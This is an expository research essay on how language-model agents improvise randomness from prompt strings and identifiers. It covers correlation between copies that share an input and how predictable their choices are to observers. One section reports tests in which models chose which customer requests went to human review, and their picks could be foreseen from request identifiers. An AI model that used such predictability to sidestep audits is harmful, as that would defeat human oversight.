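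This rule has a small flaw. Because 256 and 100 are both multiples of four, the last character alone determines the remainder when the result is divided by four. But even if every string ended in the same character, well-mixed strings would still give heads 28% or 32% of the time, depending on that character, which is close enough for most purposes.

Arithmetic mistakes don't necessarily make the draw unfair either. Sakana AI illustrates the method with the string xK9mQ3p and gives the sum of its character codes as 735, but the correct sum is 605. Both numbers are odd, so the result is tails either way. Even an error that changed the result would be harmless if it favoured neither side.

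In practice, errors do seem to make the choices somewhat worse. Longer strings should in theory give better choices, and when Misaki and Akiba asked DeepSeek-R1 for strings of a certain length, its score on the nine-option task improved from 138 with eight characters to 19 with 24. But the score worsened to 52 when they asked for 128 characters, probably because the model made more mistakes on longer calculations. A UUID has 32 digits without its hyphens, which is close to the best length.

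A bad rule for turning the string into a choice caused more trouble than bad arithmetic. QwQ-32B did slightly worse on a fair coin with the method than without it, so the researchers examined 1,000 of the strings it generated and found that 947 began with a 7. In 50 answers, the model used only the first character, although the rest of the string could have supplied plenty of randomness. Of those 50 strings, 45 began with a 7, and 43 of the 45 led to tails. When the researchers removed these cases, the distribution was close to ideal.

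### A test against opponents

Misaki and Akiba also tested whether an opponent could exploit the choices. DeepSeek-R1 played 100-game matches of rock-paper-scissors against ten programs built to detect patterns in an opponent's moves. A win scored one point and a loss minus one. The programs were given all earlier moves on both sides, but the model was given none. With the string method, the model's average score was near zero, as expected from random play. It scored lower when the prompt told it to follow the equilibrium strategy but didn't mention a string, and it lost consistently when it could choose freely.

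This is close to the situation the game theory describes. The programs received the moves but not the strings, and each move was calculated from a string by ordinary arithmetic. However, the model wrote a new string for every game. If it had used a session identifier that stayed the same throughout the match, a stable rule would have produced the same move 100 times, and the programs would have quickly detected the repetition.

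### A string from outside

Strings that a model writes itself vary through token sampling, while a field found in the input varies only when the input does. At temperature zero, a model that starts afresh from the same prompt should write the same string each time, but private identifiers would still differ between copies. When a prompt is repeated at a higher temperature, the model can write a new string, but a ticket number in the prompt stays the same. Random identifiers generated by a computer also lack the recurring patterns of model-written strings.

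*String Seed of Thought* includes an experiment directly relevant to fields an agent finds in its input, because DeepSeek-R1 was given a string instead of writing its own. The model used the string to choose among 2 to 64 options, with equal or unequal probabilities. The string was new for every answer in one version and always the same in the other. With the fixed string, a rule applied strictly and consistently would always pick the same option, so only token sampling could vary the result.

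The new strings brought the answers closer to the target distribution than a prompt without a string did. Misaki and Akiba conclude that models can choose at random if they have a source of randomness. When the probabilities were unequal, the model's own strings brought the answers even closer to the target, and the researchers suggest that the model writes strings of a length and kind that it can process easily.

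They found much the same in open-ended tasks, such as writing a story or naming a horse. They collected eight replies from DeepSeek-R1 to each of 100 prompts and counted how many were meaningfully different.

| Source of randomness | Different replies out of eight |
|---|---|
| Instruction to be varied, no string | 4.70 |
| Random-number tool | 5.72 |
| New random string in the prompt | 6.00 |
| String written by the model | 6.19 |

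The 24-character string in the prompt gave nearly nine-tenths of the improvement that the model's own string gave. The tool did worse, mainly because the model often called it with a wrong name or wrong arguments. This slightly favours input as a source of randomness, because a model can use a field already in its prompt without calling a tool.

An agent with a private identifier faces almost the same task as DeepSeek-R1 with a new string from outside. The main difference is that DeepSeek-R1's prompt included instructions on what the string was for, while an agent with a ticket number has to use it without being told to. Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash followed the threshold rule much less closely when the identifier was named record_id than when it was named agent_id. The DeepSeek-R1 experiment therefore supports the claim that a model can turn private input into a good draw, but not that it will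 do so unprompted.

### Training with random prefixes

In all these cases the model works out its choice in writing. Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, instead trained models to respond directly to a random string. They put a meaningless prefix before each training example (by default, ten random capital letters for their larger model), then gave the trained model new prefixes and collected its outputs. They call this *seed-conditioning*.

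The tasks were small puzzles with many correct answers. In one, the model learned a family network of five parents with 500 children each and had to name two siblings and their parent. The score was the share of its answers that were correct, absent from the training data and different from each other.

The most relevant result is for greedy decoding (temperature zero), where the output depends only on the input, so copies with the same prompt would all write the same thing. With random prefixes, the models still produced many different, correct answers, and longer prefixes produced more. The larger model, Gemma with two billion parameters, scored almost zero without a random prefix, even with token sampling.

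Nagarajan and colleagues don't claim to know why this works, since the prefixes were unrelated to the examples they came with. One of their guesses is that a prefix lets the model commit to a single idea at the start instead of weighing several at every token. They also caution that the method needs special training and may not carry over to realistic data. With the smaller model, prefixes beat token sampling on two of the four tasks only when sampling was limited to the 50 most likely tokens, a common setting. The score measures variety, so the results don't show that a model could use prefixes to hit a target rate such as one third. *Learning Randomized Algorithms with Transformers* (2024) describes a related design that attaches random numbers to the input inside the network.

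The evidence is thinner for models without such training. *Moir* (2026) reports on texts that OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, an openly available model, wrote freely from an empty prompt. More than 52% of them began with the same token, a marker that opens the assistant's turn. With one random token added at the start, the most common first token appeared in only 0.66% of texts. But different beginnings can be expected to lead to different continuations, so this result is little evidence about deliberate choices.

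A personal blog post, *Randomness in Language Models* (2025), describes tests that combined random prefixes with greedy decoding in ordinary models. The prefixes did not make jokes more varied than token sampling did. With them, two Gemma 3 models did somewhat better on science questions but worse on competition mathematics. The tests were too small and noisy to settle much, but they suggest that a random string that merely appears in the prompt is of little use as a coin. A model that hasn't been trained to use such a string probably has to compute something from it, as DeepSeek-R1 did when it added up character codes.

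## The case that copies with the same input share one draw

A private identifier can replace a coin toss because each copy has its own. If several copies read the same identifier and strictly follow the same rule, they share a single draw and all make the same choice.

This problem is well known in distributed computing, the study of machines that work on a task together. Suppose several identical machines must choose one of themselves as leader. *The Topology of Randomized Symmetry-Breaking Distributed Computing* (Fraigniaud, Gelles and Lotker, 2021) credits Angluin (1980) with showing that if they all follow a deterministic procedure, they all return the same output, so they can't pick a single leader. Random bits solve the problem when each machine has its own source. But if the machines all draw from one source and can only post messages on an anonymous common board, they stay in identical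 states for ever.

Fraigniaud and colleagues prove that machines with such a board can eventually elect a leader if and only if at least one source of randomness feeds only one machine. If three machines share a source and a fourth has its own, the fourth can become leader, but two pairs that each share a source can never elect one. Machines that should have separate sources don't always have them. In the same paper, Fraigniaud and colleagues mention more than 250,000 supposedly independent devices that had generated the same random login keys.

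Copies of a language model have one advantage over these machines, which is that token sampling gives each copy some private randomness even if the inputs are identical. It is unclear how much that randomness affects the choice.

### The correlation between two copies

Let *π*(*x*), written *p*(*x*) earlier, be the probability that a copy acts after reading input *x*. Here *p* is the average rate at which copies act, *p* = E[*π*(*X*)], where E stands for the average over all inputs.

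Suppose two copies read the same input *x* and their sampling noise is separate. Then each acts with probability *π*(*x*), and both act with probability *π*(*x*)². Averaged over inputs, the probability that both act is E[*π*(*X*)²]. If the choices were independent, it would be *p*². The difference is the covariance of the two choices:

covariance = E[*π*(*X*)²] − (E[*π*(*X*)])² = Var(*π*(*X*))

So the covariance of two copies' choices is the variance of the acting probability from one input to another. A choice coded as 1 or 0 has variance *p*(1 − *p*), and dividing by it gives the correlation:

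*ρ* = Var(*π*(*X*)) / (*p*(1 − *p*))

The table applies this to four imaginary models that share an identifier and act a third of the time on average, but differ in how closely they follow the threshold rule.

| Chance of acting on an identifier below one third | Chance of acting on one above it | Both copies act | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
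| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0 |

The correlation is 1 if the model follows the rule exactly and 0 if it ignores the field. If the model acts at the target rate and nothing else in the input affects its choice, the correlation is the square of the threshold effect (the first column minus the second), so an effect of 0.5 produces a correlation of only 0.25. If the model also responds to other features of the shared input, *π*(*X*) varies more and the correlation is higher, so the squared effect is a lower limit.

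The correlation between the copies' choices can't be negative, because it is proportional to a variance. If each copy acts a third of the time, exactly one of two copies acts in at most 4/9 of cases, the same share that independent draws would give. No rule applied to a shared input can make copies of a model take turns or divide the work, unless something else tells them apart.

The formula also holds for forked copies if their later messages are independent of each other given the shared history. One averages the acting probability over everything a branch might read after the fork, then takes the variance over histories. If the model bases its choice entirely on something private to the branch and unrelated to the history, this average is the same for every history, so the correlation is zero however much text the branches share.

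### Identical prompts and identical choices

In the preliminary screen by Ezaki and colleagues, Gemini's reasoning summaries often contained the argument that identical agents with identical prompts will make identical choices. Under that assumption, either everyone participates, with a loss of 4/9, or nobody does, with a loss of 1/9, so staying out is better.

The comparison of losses is right, but identical prompts guarantee only that the copies have the same *probability* of acting. If that probability is one third and each copy's noise is independent, four copies all make the same choice in 17 of 81 cases, about 21%.

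Ezaki and colleagues tested Sol and Luna in groups of four copies of the same model, all with the same prompt and no identifier. All four copies of Sol made the same choice in 39% of groups, compared with the 33% expected from independent agents with the same participation rate. Luna's copies all matched in 64% of groups, compared with about 63% expected from independent agents. Both of Luna's figures are high only because it rarely participated (11% of the time).

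When its input had no identifier, Gemini 3.8 Flash never participated, so its copies always agreed. The argument in its summaries is self-fulfilling, since a model that accepts it stays out every time. The copies' agreement doesn't show that their choices were correlated, because those choices never varied, and the copies would have agreed just as well with four unrelated prompts. A shared draw would lead them to participate together on some inputs and stay out together on others.

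Much of the evidence that copies make the same choices may reflect fixed preferences of this kind. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) analysed about 53,000 games that models played with copies of themselves. In games that reward players for choosing differently, two copies with symmetric information were more likely to pick the same action than different ones. A shared preference for one action would explain this result even if neither copy made a draw.

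At a temperature of zero, *π*(*x*) should be 0 or 1 for every input. *Theory of Scene* (2026) tested copies that had to cover all the targets in a scene without exchanging messages. In its competitive setting, agents with identical prompts completed no episodes at temperature zero. Higher temperatures separated them on some steps, but they could still collide on any step, since two copies that choose evenly between two targets will collide half the time.

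Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial model services still vary their answers to the same input at temperature zero. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) traces this to rounding. A computer rounds each sum, so the order in which it adds numbers can affect the last digit, and that order depends on how many other requests the service is processing in the same batch. This tiny difference can change which token ranks first only when the top two have almost equal scores, so it is a poor source of randomness. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that models whose probabilities are concentrated near 0 or 1 are less sensitive to it. A model that strictly follows a threshold probably has such probabilities for most identifiers.

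The opposite failure can happen when copies share their random numbers. The sampler gets these numbers from a generator with an internal state. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain that a model's output is fully determined once the model, context, decoding method, generator state and numerical environment are fixed. If an operator gives every copy the same generator state, identical prompts should lead to identical choices even when *π*(*x*) is one third.

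Hydari and Iqbal also warn that requests that look identical to the user may give the model different contexts, for example if the agent retrieves different documents each time.

### How one draw affects a group

The same correlation determines how widely the participation rate of a whole group varies. With *n* copies, the variance of the number of participants consists of *n* individual variances, *p*(1 − *p*) each, and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, *ρp*(1 − *p*) each. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the fraction that participates. With the penalty for a wrong average rate, the expected loss in the group task is

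*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* · (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) + (*p* − *q*)²

For four agents that each participate a third of the time, the loss is 0.056 if they choose independently and 0.222 if they all follow one draw. If they never participate, the loss is 0.111. For a group of four, random participation at the correct rate is therefore worse than no participation once the correlation between their choices exceeds one third.

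Larger groups don't help if the correlation is 1. A hundred independent agents would have an expected loss of 0.002, but a hundred copies that follow one draw still have a loss of 0.222. Between these extremes, a group of *n* varies as much as a smaller group of independent agents, whose size is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

This effective size never exceeds 1/*ρ*. Statisticians use the same correction for surveys in which people from one household or school give similar answers, and *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses it for language models that vote on an answer. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the example of a thousand voters with a correlation of 0.1, who are equivalent to about ten independent ones. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the correlation between copies' forecasting errors was about 0.68, so ten copies of a model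 were equivalent to only 1.4 independent forecasters. That study measured mistakes on questions with right answers, where copies share knowledge as well as inputs, but the same formula applies to random choices.

### Groups with private, shared and no identifiers

Ezaki and colleagues tested the prediction on Sol, Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash (at its low reasoning setting). For each model and condition, they formed 64 groups of four, with a target of one third. Each member chose in a separate call, and all members of a group saw the same subject line. The random identifier, in a field called agent_id, was private to each member, shared by the group, or absent, depending on the condition. The last column of the table gives the share of unanimous groups expected from independent agents with the same participation rate.

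| Model | Identifier | Participation | Loss | Unanimous groups | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | Private | 36% | 0.041 | 13% | 19% |
| Sol | Shared | 36% | 0.211 | 91% | 19% |
| Sol | None | 24% | 0.067 | 39% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Private | 30% | 0.047 | 20% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Shared | 32% | 0.192 | 88% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | None | 0% | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
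| Luna | Private | 36% | 0.051 | 14% | 19% |
| Luna | Shared | 36% | 0.092 | 33% | 19% |
| Luna | None | 11% | 0.076 | 64% | 63% |

When copies of Sol or Gemini shared an identifier, their participation rate hardly changed, but their loss rose to between 3.5 and 3.8 times that of independent draws. Identical prompts can't fully explain Sol's increase, because its prompts were also identical in the groups without an identifier, and those groups were close to independent.

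Ezaki and colleagues also split each loss into a part due to the wrong average rate, a part that independent agents would have anyway, and a part due to covariance. With a shared identifier, covariance accounted for 0.153 of Sol's loss and 0.138 of Gemini's, while the wrong average rate accounted for less than 0.001 of either. These components imply correlations of about 0.90 for Sol and 0.85 for Gemini. Four copies of Sol therefore varied about as much as a single agent, by the formula for effective size.

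Luna's correlation was only about 0.20, so its groups of four copies were equivalent to about 2.5 independent agents. This fits its weaker and more mixed use of the identifier. Even at this correlation, no number of copies would be equivalent to more than about five independent agents.

A few copies chose differently from the rest of their group. If each copy of Sol had gone against the rule with a probability of 2.3%, independently of the others, about 91% of groups would have been unanimous, as observed. The corresponding probability for Gemini is about 3%. Token sampling therefore still changed choices in these groups, but only rarely.

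With private identifiers, Sol's loss was lower than the 0.056 expected from independent draws at one third. The researchers drew the identifiers once and showed the same ones to every model. That draw seems to have been slightly lucky, so the low loss isn't evidence that Sol's copies coordinated. The researchers' forecast, which took the actual identifiers into account, was a loss of 0.049 for Sol and 0.046 for Gemini. In another condition, each agent had a private random number instead of an identifier. Agents of all three models participated exactly when their number was below one third, and each model's loss was 0.051.

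The researchers based their forecasts on single agents' answers in the earlier test of 64 identifiers, and fixed the forecasts before collecting any group data. For shared identifiers, they predicted losses of 0.197 for Sol, 0.185 for Gemini and 0.109 for Luna, which were fairly close to the results. A simpler forecast, using only each model's overall rate and how much its choices varied between identifiers, predicted these average losses about as well. The formula implies this, because the average loss depends only on *p* and *ρ*. Knowing the actual identifier did help predict which groups would participate.

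### Shared text without an identifier

Copies can also share a draw when the prompt has no identifier. Before the tests with identifiers, Ezaki and colleagues ran a larger experiment that gave the group task in Japanese to groups of four copies of Sol. In some groups all four copies had the same irrelevant subject line, and in others each had a different one. Both arrangements used the same set of prompts overall, so only the grouping differed.

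Reasoning reduced the loss by 0.029 more when the subject lines differed than when they were the same (98.3% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.043). A shared identifier raised Sol's loss by 0.17, about six times as much. A smaller effect from the subject line is plausible if it changes the probability of participating without deciding the choice. Sol's use of subject lines was much weaker or absent in the other languages tested, so this result may not extend far beyond the Japanese prompts.

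An earlier exploratory pilot with groups of 18 and 72 copies found a similar gap of 0.026. The gap disappeared (−0.001) when each copy also had a private identifier. This suggests that copies can base their choice on an obvious private field instead of the shared text, although the pilot was not designed to establish that.

### Asking the same model twice

It isn't necessary to run groups to measure the correlation. Two answers from one model to the same prompt are the choices of two copies with the same input, and they agree with probability

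1 − 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *ρ*)

If *ρ* is zero, this is the agreement expected by chance. The correlation is therefore the observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by one minus chance agreement. Statisticians call this ratio Cohen's kappa.

The study of 64 identifiers ran every prompt twice in each setting with reasoning, at a target of one third. In the four settings that followed thresholds, the two answers agreed 78% to 92% of the time, against about 50% for independent draws. Sol had the highest agreement, 92%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.84. Claude's answers agreed 69% of the time, Luna's 63% and those of GPT-5.4 mini 60%.

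The choices were also stable over time. About a day and a half after the group tests, the researchers sent Sol and Gemini the same prompts again, with the same private or shared identifiers. Between 91% and 96% of the answers matched the earlier ones, compared with the 54% to 57% expected from independent draws. An agent with no memory of its earlier choices would therefore have repeated most of them.

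Repeated answers can also reveal a dependence that a known rule does not explain. When the shared field was called record_id instead of agent_id, Sol's threshold effect was about 0.46. The threshold rule alone would imply a correlation of about the square of that, 0.21. But 59% of Sol's groups were unanimous, against 19% expected, and the loss rose from 0.055 with private identifiers to 0.149 with a shared one. This implies a correlation of about 0.55. Sol was evidently responding to something else in the identifier, perhaps other digits. An operator who tested only for thresholds would have underestimated the correlation between copies.

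Two copies' choices are correlated across many identifiers but independent for any one identifier, because the only randomness left is then each copy's separate noise. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) examine the same ambiguity in claims that different AI models make the same mistakes too often. When they took the difficulty of each question into account, much of the apparent correlation vanished, and some of it became slightly negative. They also prove that an analyst who allows enough hidden factors can explain any pattern of yes-or-no answers as independent choices.

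An analyst who controlled for the identifier in advance would find no correlation between copies of Sol. But agents told to act a third of the time, independently of each other, should have the same probability of acting whatever the identifier is. If the probability instead jumps between 0 and 1 depending on the identifier, the analysis should detect that departure from the instruction, and controlling for the identifier would hide it.

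### Whether different models share a draw

An operator might avoid the problem by using several models. If models A and B read the same input and their noise is separate, the covariance of their choices is Cov(*π*ᴬ(*X*), *π*ᴮ(*X*)). The covariance can be close to zero even if both models follow strict rules, as with the threshold and residue rules at a target of one third.

Four agents that share an identifier, two with each rule, would then have an expected loss of about 0.111, the same as two independent agents, because each pair still follows one draw. Adding more agents with the same two rules would not lower the loss, but adding a third, unrelated rule would.

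Different models often choose the same rule. Ezaki and colleagues compared models' answers to the same 64 identifiers at targets from one fifth to one third. Sol and the Gemini models agreed in 91% to 95% of cases, whereas independent draws would have agreed in 53%. Although these models come from different developers, they agreed with each other about as often as each agreed with itself. Models with different rules agreed less often. Sol and Claude, for example, agreed in 60% of cases.

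Mixing Sol with Gemini would therefore probably not make their choices much more independent. Mixing either with a model that uses remainders might help more. The comparison was exploratory, and Ezaki and colleagues did not test groups of different models.

Work on other tasks also suggests that using different models adds less independence than their number implies. *Wavering Oracles* (2026) found that the errors of seven different models had an average correlation of 0.285, which made them equivalent to about 2.6 independent models. Errors on factual questions can coincide because the questions are hard or the training data overlap. Models that read identifiers by the same rule are more strongly correlated. If Sol and Gemini participated at similar rates, their agreement corresponds to a correlation of 0.8 to 0.9.

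## The case that such choices are predictable

If two copies of Sol nearly always make the same choice when they read the same identifier, anyone who has seen one copy's choice can predict the other's. Someone who knows the rule Sol uses to turn an identifier into a choice can predict it from the identifier alone.

This is consistent with the argument that private input works as a coin flip, which depends on nobody else knowing the identifier. Some observers may know it.

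### Four observers

Observers can differ in what they know about an agent and what they can do to it:

- An *outsider* knows only how often the agent acts.
- A *reader* also sees the agent's input, but doesn't know what the agent does with it.
- A *simulator* sees the input and either knows the rule or can run a copy of the model on that input.
- A *setter* has the simulator's knowledge and also decides what the input contains.

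The outsider's best strategy is to always guess the more common choice. If the agent acts with probability *p*, this guess is right with probability max(*p*, 1 − *p*). For an agent that acts one third of the time, the guess is right two times in three.

The simulator can adapt the guess to the input. On input *x*, the agent acts with probability *π*(*x*), so the better guess is right with probability max(*π*(*x*), 1 − *π*(*x*)). The simulator's success rate is the average of this over all inputs:

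E[max(*π*(*X*), 1 − *π*(*X*))]

The simulator's accuracy can't be lower than the outsider's, because the simulator can ignore the input. It is 100% if the agent always follows its rule. If the agent acts on 90% of identifiers below one third and 5% of those above, the simulator is right 93% of the time.

Knowing the input doesn't always improve the guess, though. Suppose the agent acts half the time on identifiers below one third and a quarter of the time on the others. "Does not act" is always at least as good a guess as "acts", so the simulator is right two times in three, the same as the outsider. Two copies of this agent that shared an identifier would still be slightly correlated (0.06), so choices can be dependent without being easier to guess. The simulator does know more than the outsider, which would help if missing an action were much worse than raising a false alarm.

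The reader's accuracy depends on which rules the reader thinks the agent might be using. Suppose an agent strictly follows either the threshold rule or the residue rule at a rate of one third, and the reader considers them equally likely. The two rules agree on five identifiers in nine, so the reader always predicts those choices correctly. The reader has an even chance on the other four, and so is right seven times in nine overall. Seeing the agent choose on a single identifier where the rules disagree tells the reader which rule it follows, and the reader can then predict every later choice by simulating that rule.

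If *π*(*x*) is 0 for some inputs and 1 for others, the setter can decide what the agent does, which matters more than being able to predict it.

### A coin made from the clock

Suppose an agent plays matching pennies against an opponent who wins if the two choices match. The agent chooses heads if the current second is even and tails if it is odd. An opponent who has no idea what the second is wins half the time, as they would against a real coin, but one who knows the exact second always wins.

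Now suppose the opponent's clock is equally likely to be one second slow, exactly right or one second fast. If it reads 20 seconds past the minute, the true second is 19, 20 or 21. Two of these are odd, so the opponent wins two times in three by betting on tails, even though the clock shows an even second.

The agent might try to fix this by hashing the time and using one bit of the result. Assume the opponent knows the hash function, and that its output bits behave like separate fair coin tosses, one for each second. The opponent can calculate the bits for all three possible seconds and bet on the majority. With probability 1/4, all three bits are the same and the opponent is certain to win. Otherwise the bits split two to one, and the opponent wins two times in three. On average, the opponent wins with probability

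1/4 · 1 + 3/4 · 2/3 = 3/4

So hashing makes the agent easier to beat. Even and odd seconds alternate, so the three candidate seconds can all give the same answer only after hashing. Hashing also adds no entropy, because the opponent still has the same three seconds to consider.

| What the opponent knows about the time | Wins against even/odd | Average wins against a known hash |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 |
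| The minute, but not the second | 1/2 | 0.55 |
| The second, with an error of −1, 0 or +1 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| The second, with an error of −2, 0 or +2 | always | 3/4 |
| The exact second | always | always |

In the row with errors of two seconds, the three candidates are all even or all odd, so the simple rule reveals the choice completely, while the hash sometimes maps them to different choices. A hash protects against patterns like this one, but it can't compensate for an opponent's knowing roughly what time it is. An opponent who knows only the hour wins just 50.7% of the time on average.

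### Netscape's seed

Netscape's web browser had a similar flaw in the 1990s, with much more at stake. It encrypted credit-card numbers and other private data with secret keys, which it calculated from a seed. Netscape would not release the details of this method, so Goldberg and Wagner worked it out by decompiling the program by hand, as they describe in *Randomness and the Netscape Browser* (1996). The seed depended only on the time of day, the ID number the operating system had assigned to the running browser, and the ID number of the process that had started it. Netscape mixed these using MD5, a hash function that was highly regarded at the time.

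The number of seeds an attacker had to try depended on whether the attacker had an account on the same computer. An attacker with an account could look up both process numbers and learn the time to within a second by watching network traffic. That left only the microseconds, with a million possible values, which an ordinary workstation could test in about 25 seconds. Without an account, an attacker faced at most 47 unknown bits, 20 for the microseconds and 27 for the process numbers, far fewer than the 128 bits of the browser's strongest keys. Process numbers were also fairly easy to guess, and Goldberg and Wagner estimated that even a remote attack should take only minutes.

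Netscape soon released a version that used more randomness. Philip Karlton (1996) of Netscape later wrote on a mailing list that the problem had been the seed, which was especially vulnerable to someone on the same machine.

In *Randomness Requirements for Security*, the standard advice on the subject, Eastlake, Schiller and Crocker (2005) generalise from failures of this kind and warn against "the fallacy of complex manipulation". If a generator turns an 8-bit seed into a 128-bit key, an attacker has to try only 256 keys, however complicated the generator is. A complicated method that nobody has analysed can even destroy the randomness of a good seed.

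Several of their other warnings apply to the fields that agents read. Clocks often provide less randomness than their specifications suggest, because some count in coarser steps than they display. Serial numbers have a lot of structure, and someone who knows roughly when a device was made may be able to guess parts of them. Combining two fields doesn't help if they are related. Eastlake and colleagues give the example of taking one bit from each of two accurate clocks, based on whether the number of minutes since midnight is even or odd. Either bit may look random, but the clocks nearly always agree, so comparing the bits gives the same answer almost every time. An agent could easily make this mistake by comparing the times a message was sent and received.

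A long prompt does not make the choice much harder to predict. Eastlake and colleagues consider someone who picks a short passage from a huge public archive and assumes that the archive's size makes the passage hard to guess. Anyone with the same archive only has to guess where the passage starts. Likewise, an agent that picks one word from a 10,000-word prompt gets at most 13.3 bits of randomness from that choice, and none if the observer knows the habit it uses to pick the word.

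They also stress that statistical tests can't establish unpredictability. If someone encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with a fixed key, the output looks highly random, but anyone with the key can predict it. Die rolls stored as ordinary text would fail many of the same tests, even though nobody can predict them. Likewise, an agent's choices can have the right rate and no visible pattern while a simulator predicts every one.

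Improvised seeds are less vulnerable than this precedent suggests. An attacker who wants a key can often try a million candidates and check each one, and Netscape's browser made checking easy by sending an unencrypted value derived from the same seed as the key. Eastlake and colleagues note that an adversary in a game normally has only one chance to use a guess. An opponent who had narrowed an agent's start time to a million equally likely values would therefore have almost no advantage in a single round of matching pennies against a hashed choice, although an attacker with that many candidates could break a Netscape key.

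Netscape's failure therefore applies mainly to timestamps and counters, which have few likely values. A random UUID has far too many possible values to guess, but it is predictable to an observer who can read it.

### Public inputs that nobody knows yet

A selection can be unpredictable when it matters even if everyone can read its inputs and knows its rule. Each year, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, has to choose ten voting members of its nominations committee at random. *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (Eastlake, 2004) describes a method that lets anyone check that the choice was fair.

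The organisers first publish a numbered list of the volunteers, the exact algorithm and the future events that will supply the random numbers, such as particular draws of government-run lotteries. After the draws, anyone can write the results in the prescribed format, add a counter and hash the string. They then divide the hash by the number of volunteers, and the remainder plus one is the position of the first person chosen. To choose the next person, they remove the first from the list, raise the counter, hash again and divide by the number of volunteers left. In Eastlake's worked example with 25 volunteers, the first remainder is 16, so volunteer 17 is chosen first.

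Before the draws, no one can predict the result, including the people who wrote the algorithm. Afterwards, anyone can work it out by running the algorithm themselves, so the public can check the result.

Much of Eastlake's advice is about preserving this property. The organisers shouldn't use anything they could influence, such as attendance at their own meetings. They shouldn't add or remove volunteers once the list is public, since even one change can alter every selection. The last source should contribute a lot of randomness, because otherwise someone with slight influence over it could work out in advance which value would suit them.

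The amount of randomness matters too. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose a committee of ten from 100 people, so a fully random choice needs about 44 bits of randomness. Choosing based only on the second within a known hour could produce at most 3,600 of those committees.

Formats also cause trouble. If a stock exchange switches from publishing volumes in thousands to publishing them in hundreds, it is unclear which figure to use. Eastlake strongly discourages sources that contain letters, but advises anyone who still uses them to remove the punctuation and convert all letters to capitals. Capitalization mattered in the earlier ticket example, where 2D71 and 2d71 led to different decisions.

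An agent that improvises a seed works in the opposite order, choosing a rule when the identifier is already in its prompt. Like GPT-5.5 with the clock, it could choose the rule to get a particular result.

### An audit at the right rate

Ezaki and colleagues tested whether the choices of Sol, Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude are predictable when the prompt explicitly asks for randomness. Each model acted as an agent that processed one customer request at a time. Company policy was to send about 1% of requests to human review, selected "at random, independently of their content", and to approve the rest automatically. The agent saw a short summary of the request (for example, a customer asks whether a product comes in a larger size) and usually a request identifier.

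Few ordinary identifiers fall in the lowest 1% of values, so Ezaki and colleagues began with 48 requests, 24 of which had identifiers in that range. At the 1% target, Sol selected 20 of those 24 requests and none of the others. When the requests had no identifier, the four models selected no requests in 384 answers. Across all conditions without a supplied random number, they selected a request 78 times in 2,304 answers. Every selected request had either a UUID below the threshold or a request number divisible by 100 (by 200 when the target was 0.5%).

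The next test used 1,008 requests with ordinary random identifiers. Sol selected nine, or 0.89%, which is about as close to 1% as one could expect. Five of the nine were among the six requests whose identifiers lay below the threshold. The other four were among 13 others whose identifiers had their last 16 bits in the lowest 1% of the possible range. Sol selected none of the remaining 989.

The researchers had predicted the threshold effect but noticed the pattern in the last bits only after seeing the answers, so they tested both on new requests. Sol selected 41 of 48 requests with low identifiers, 3 of 48 with low final bits, and none of 48 with neither. Only the threshold rule held up. A reader who infers a rule from a handful of selections can easily settle on one that fails on new requests.

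Finally, Sol received another 1,008 requests with ordinary identifiers. It selected 17 of the 18 below the threshold and none of the other 990. The probability that 17 requests drawn at random from the 1,008 would all come from those 18 is below 10⁻³⁵.

This time Sol's rate was 1.7%, but the identifiers can account for the increase. On average, about ten of 1,008 random identifiers fall below 1%. The earlier set happened to contain six, and the later one contained 18.

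An agent can select requests at the correct rate and still choose predictably, because the rate is only the average of *π*(*x*) over all requests. The rate is 1% whether the agent selects each request with probability 1% or always selects the same 1% of identifiers. Telling these cases apart requires repeating the same identifiers or comparing selected identifiers with unselected ones.

The share of correct guesses is also not very informative when so few requests are selected. In the last set, an outsider who always predicted automatic approval would have been right about 991 of 1,008 requests (98.3%) but would have foreseen none of the 17 selections. Someone who applied the threshold rule would have been right about 1,007 (99.9%), foreseeing all 17 selections and raising one false alarm.

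An error rate measured on these 17 requests would still be unbiased if the identifiers are unrelated to the content of the requests and nobody can influence or foresee them. But a random audit is also supposed to give people a reason to be careful with every request, and it can't do that for anyone who can foresee which requests will be selected.

The other three models were predictable simply because they approved almost every request, so an observer who always predicted approval would rarely be wrong. Of the 1,008 requests that all four models saw, Luna selected four, Claude two and Gemini none. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the selection rate was 1.01% for Luna, 0.71% for Claude and 0.37% for Gemini.

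The available reasoning summaries suggest why. They describe approval as the default or most likely answer in 95% of cases for Gemini, 52% for Claude and only 1% for Sol. Models that reason this way treat a 99% probability as a certainty. The six requests that Luna and Claude selected may not have been random either. Five of them fit one of four simple rules that only 5.6% of identifiers satisfied, but the researchers chose those rules after seeing the answers.

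### Predictors that run a copy

A simulator can predict the agent's choice without knowing the rule by giving a copy of the model the same input and observing its choice. The copy has its own sampling noise, so a single run matches the agent's choice with probability *π*(*x*)² + (1 − *π*(*x*))². After many runs, the simulator can tell which choice is more likely and always guess that one.

Judging by Sol's repeated answers to the 64 identifiers, a simulator with one run would have predicted Sol's choice correctly about 92% of the time. With many runs, it would have been right between 92% and 96% of the time, depending on how the remaining variation was spread over the identifiers. An outsider would have been right only about half the time, because Sol participated on roughly half of these specially chosen identifiers. An older simulation would also work, since Sol and Gemini repeated nearly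 all their group-task answers a day and a half later.

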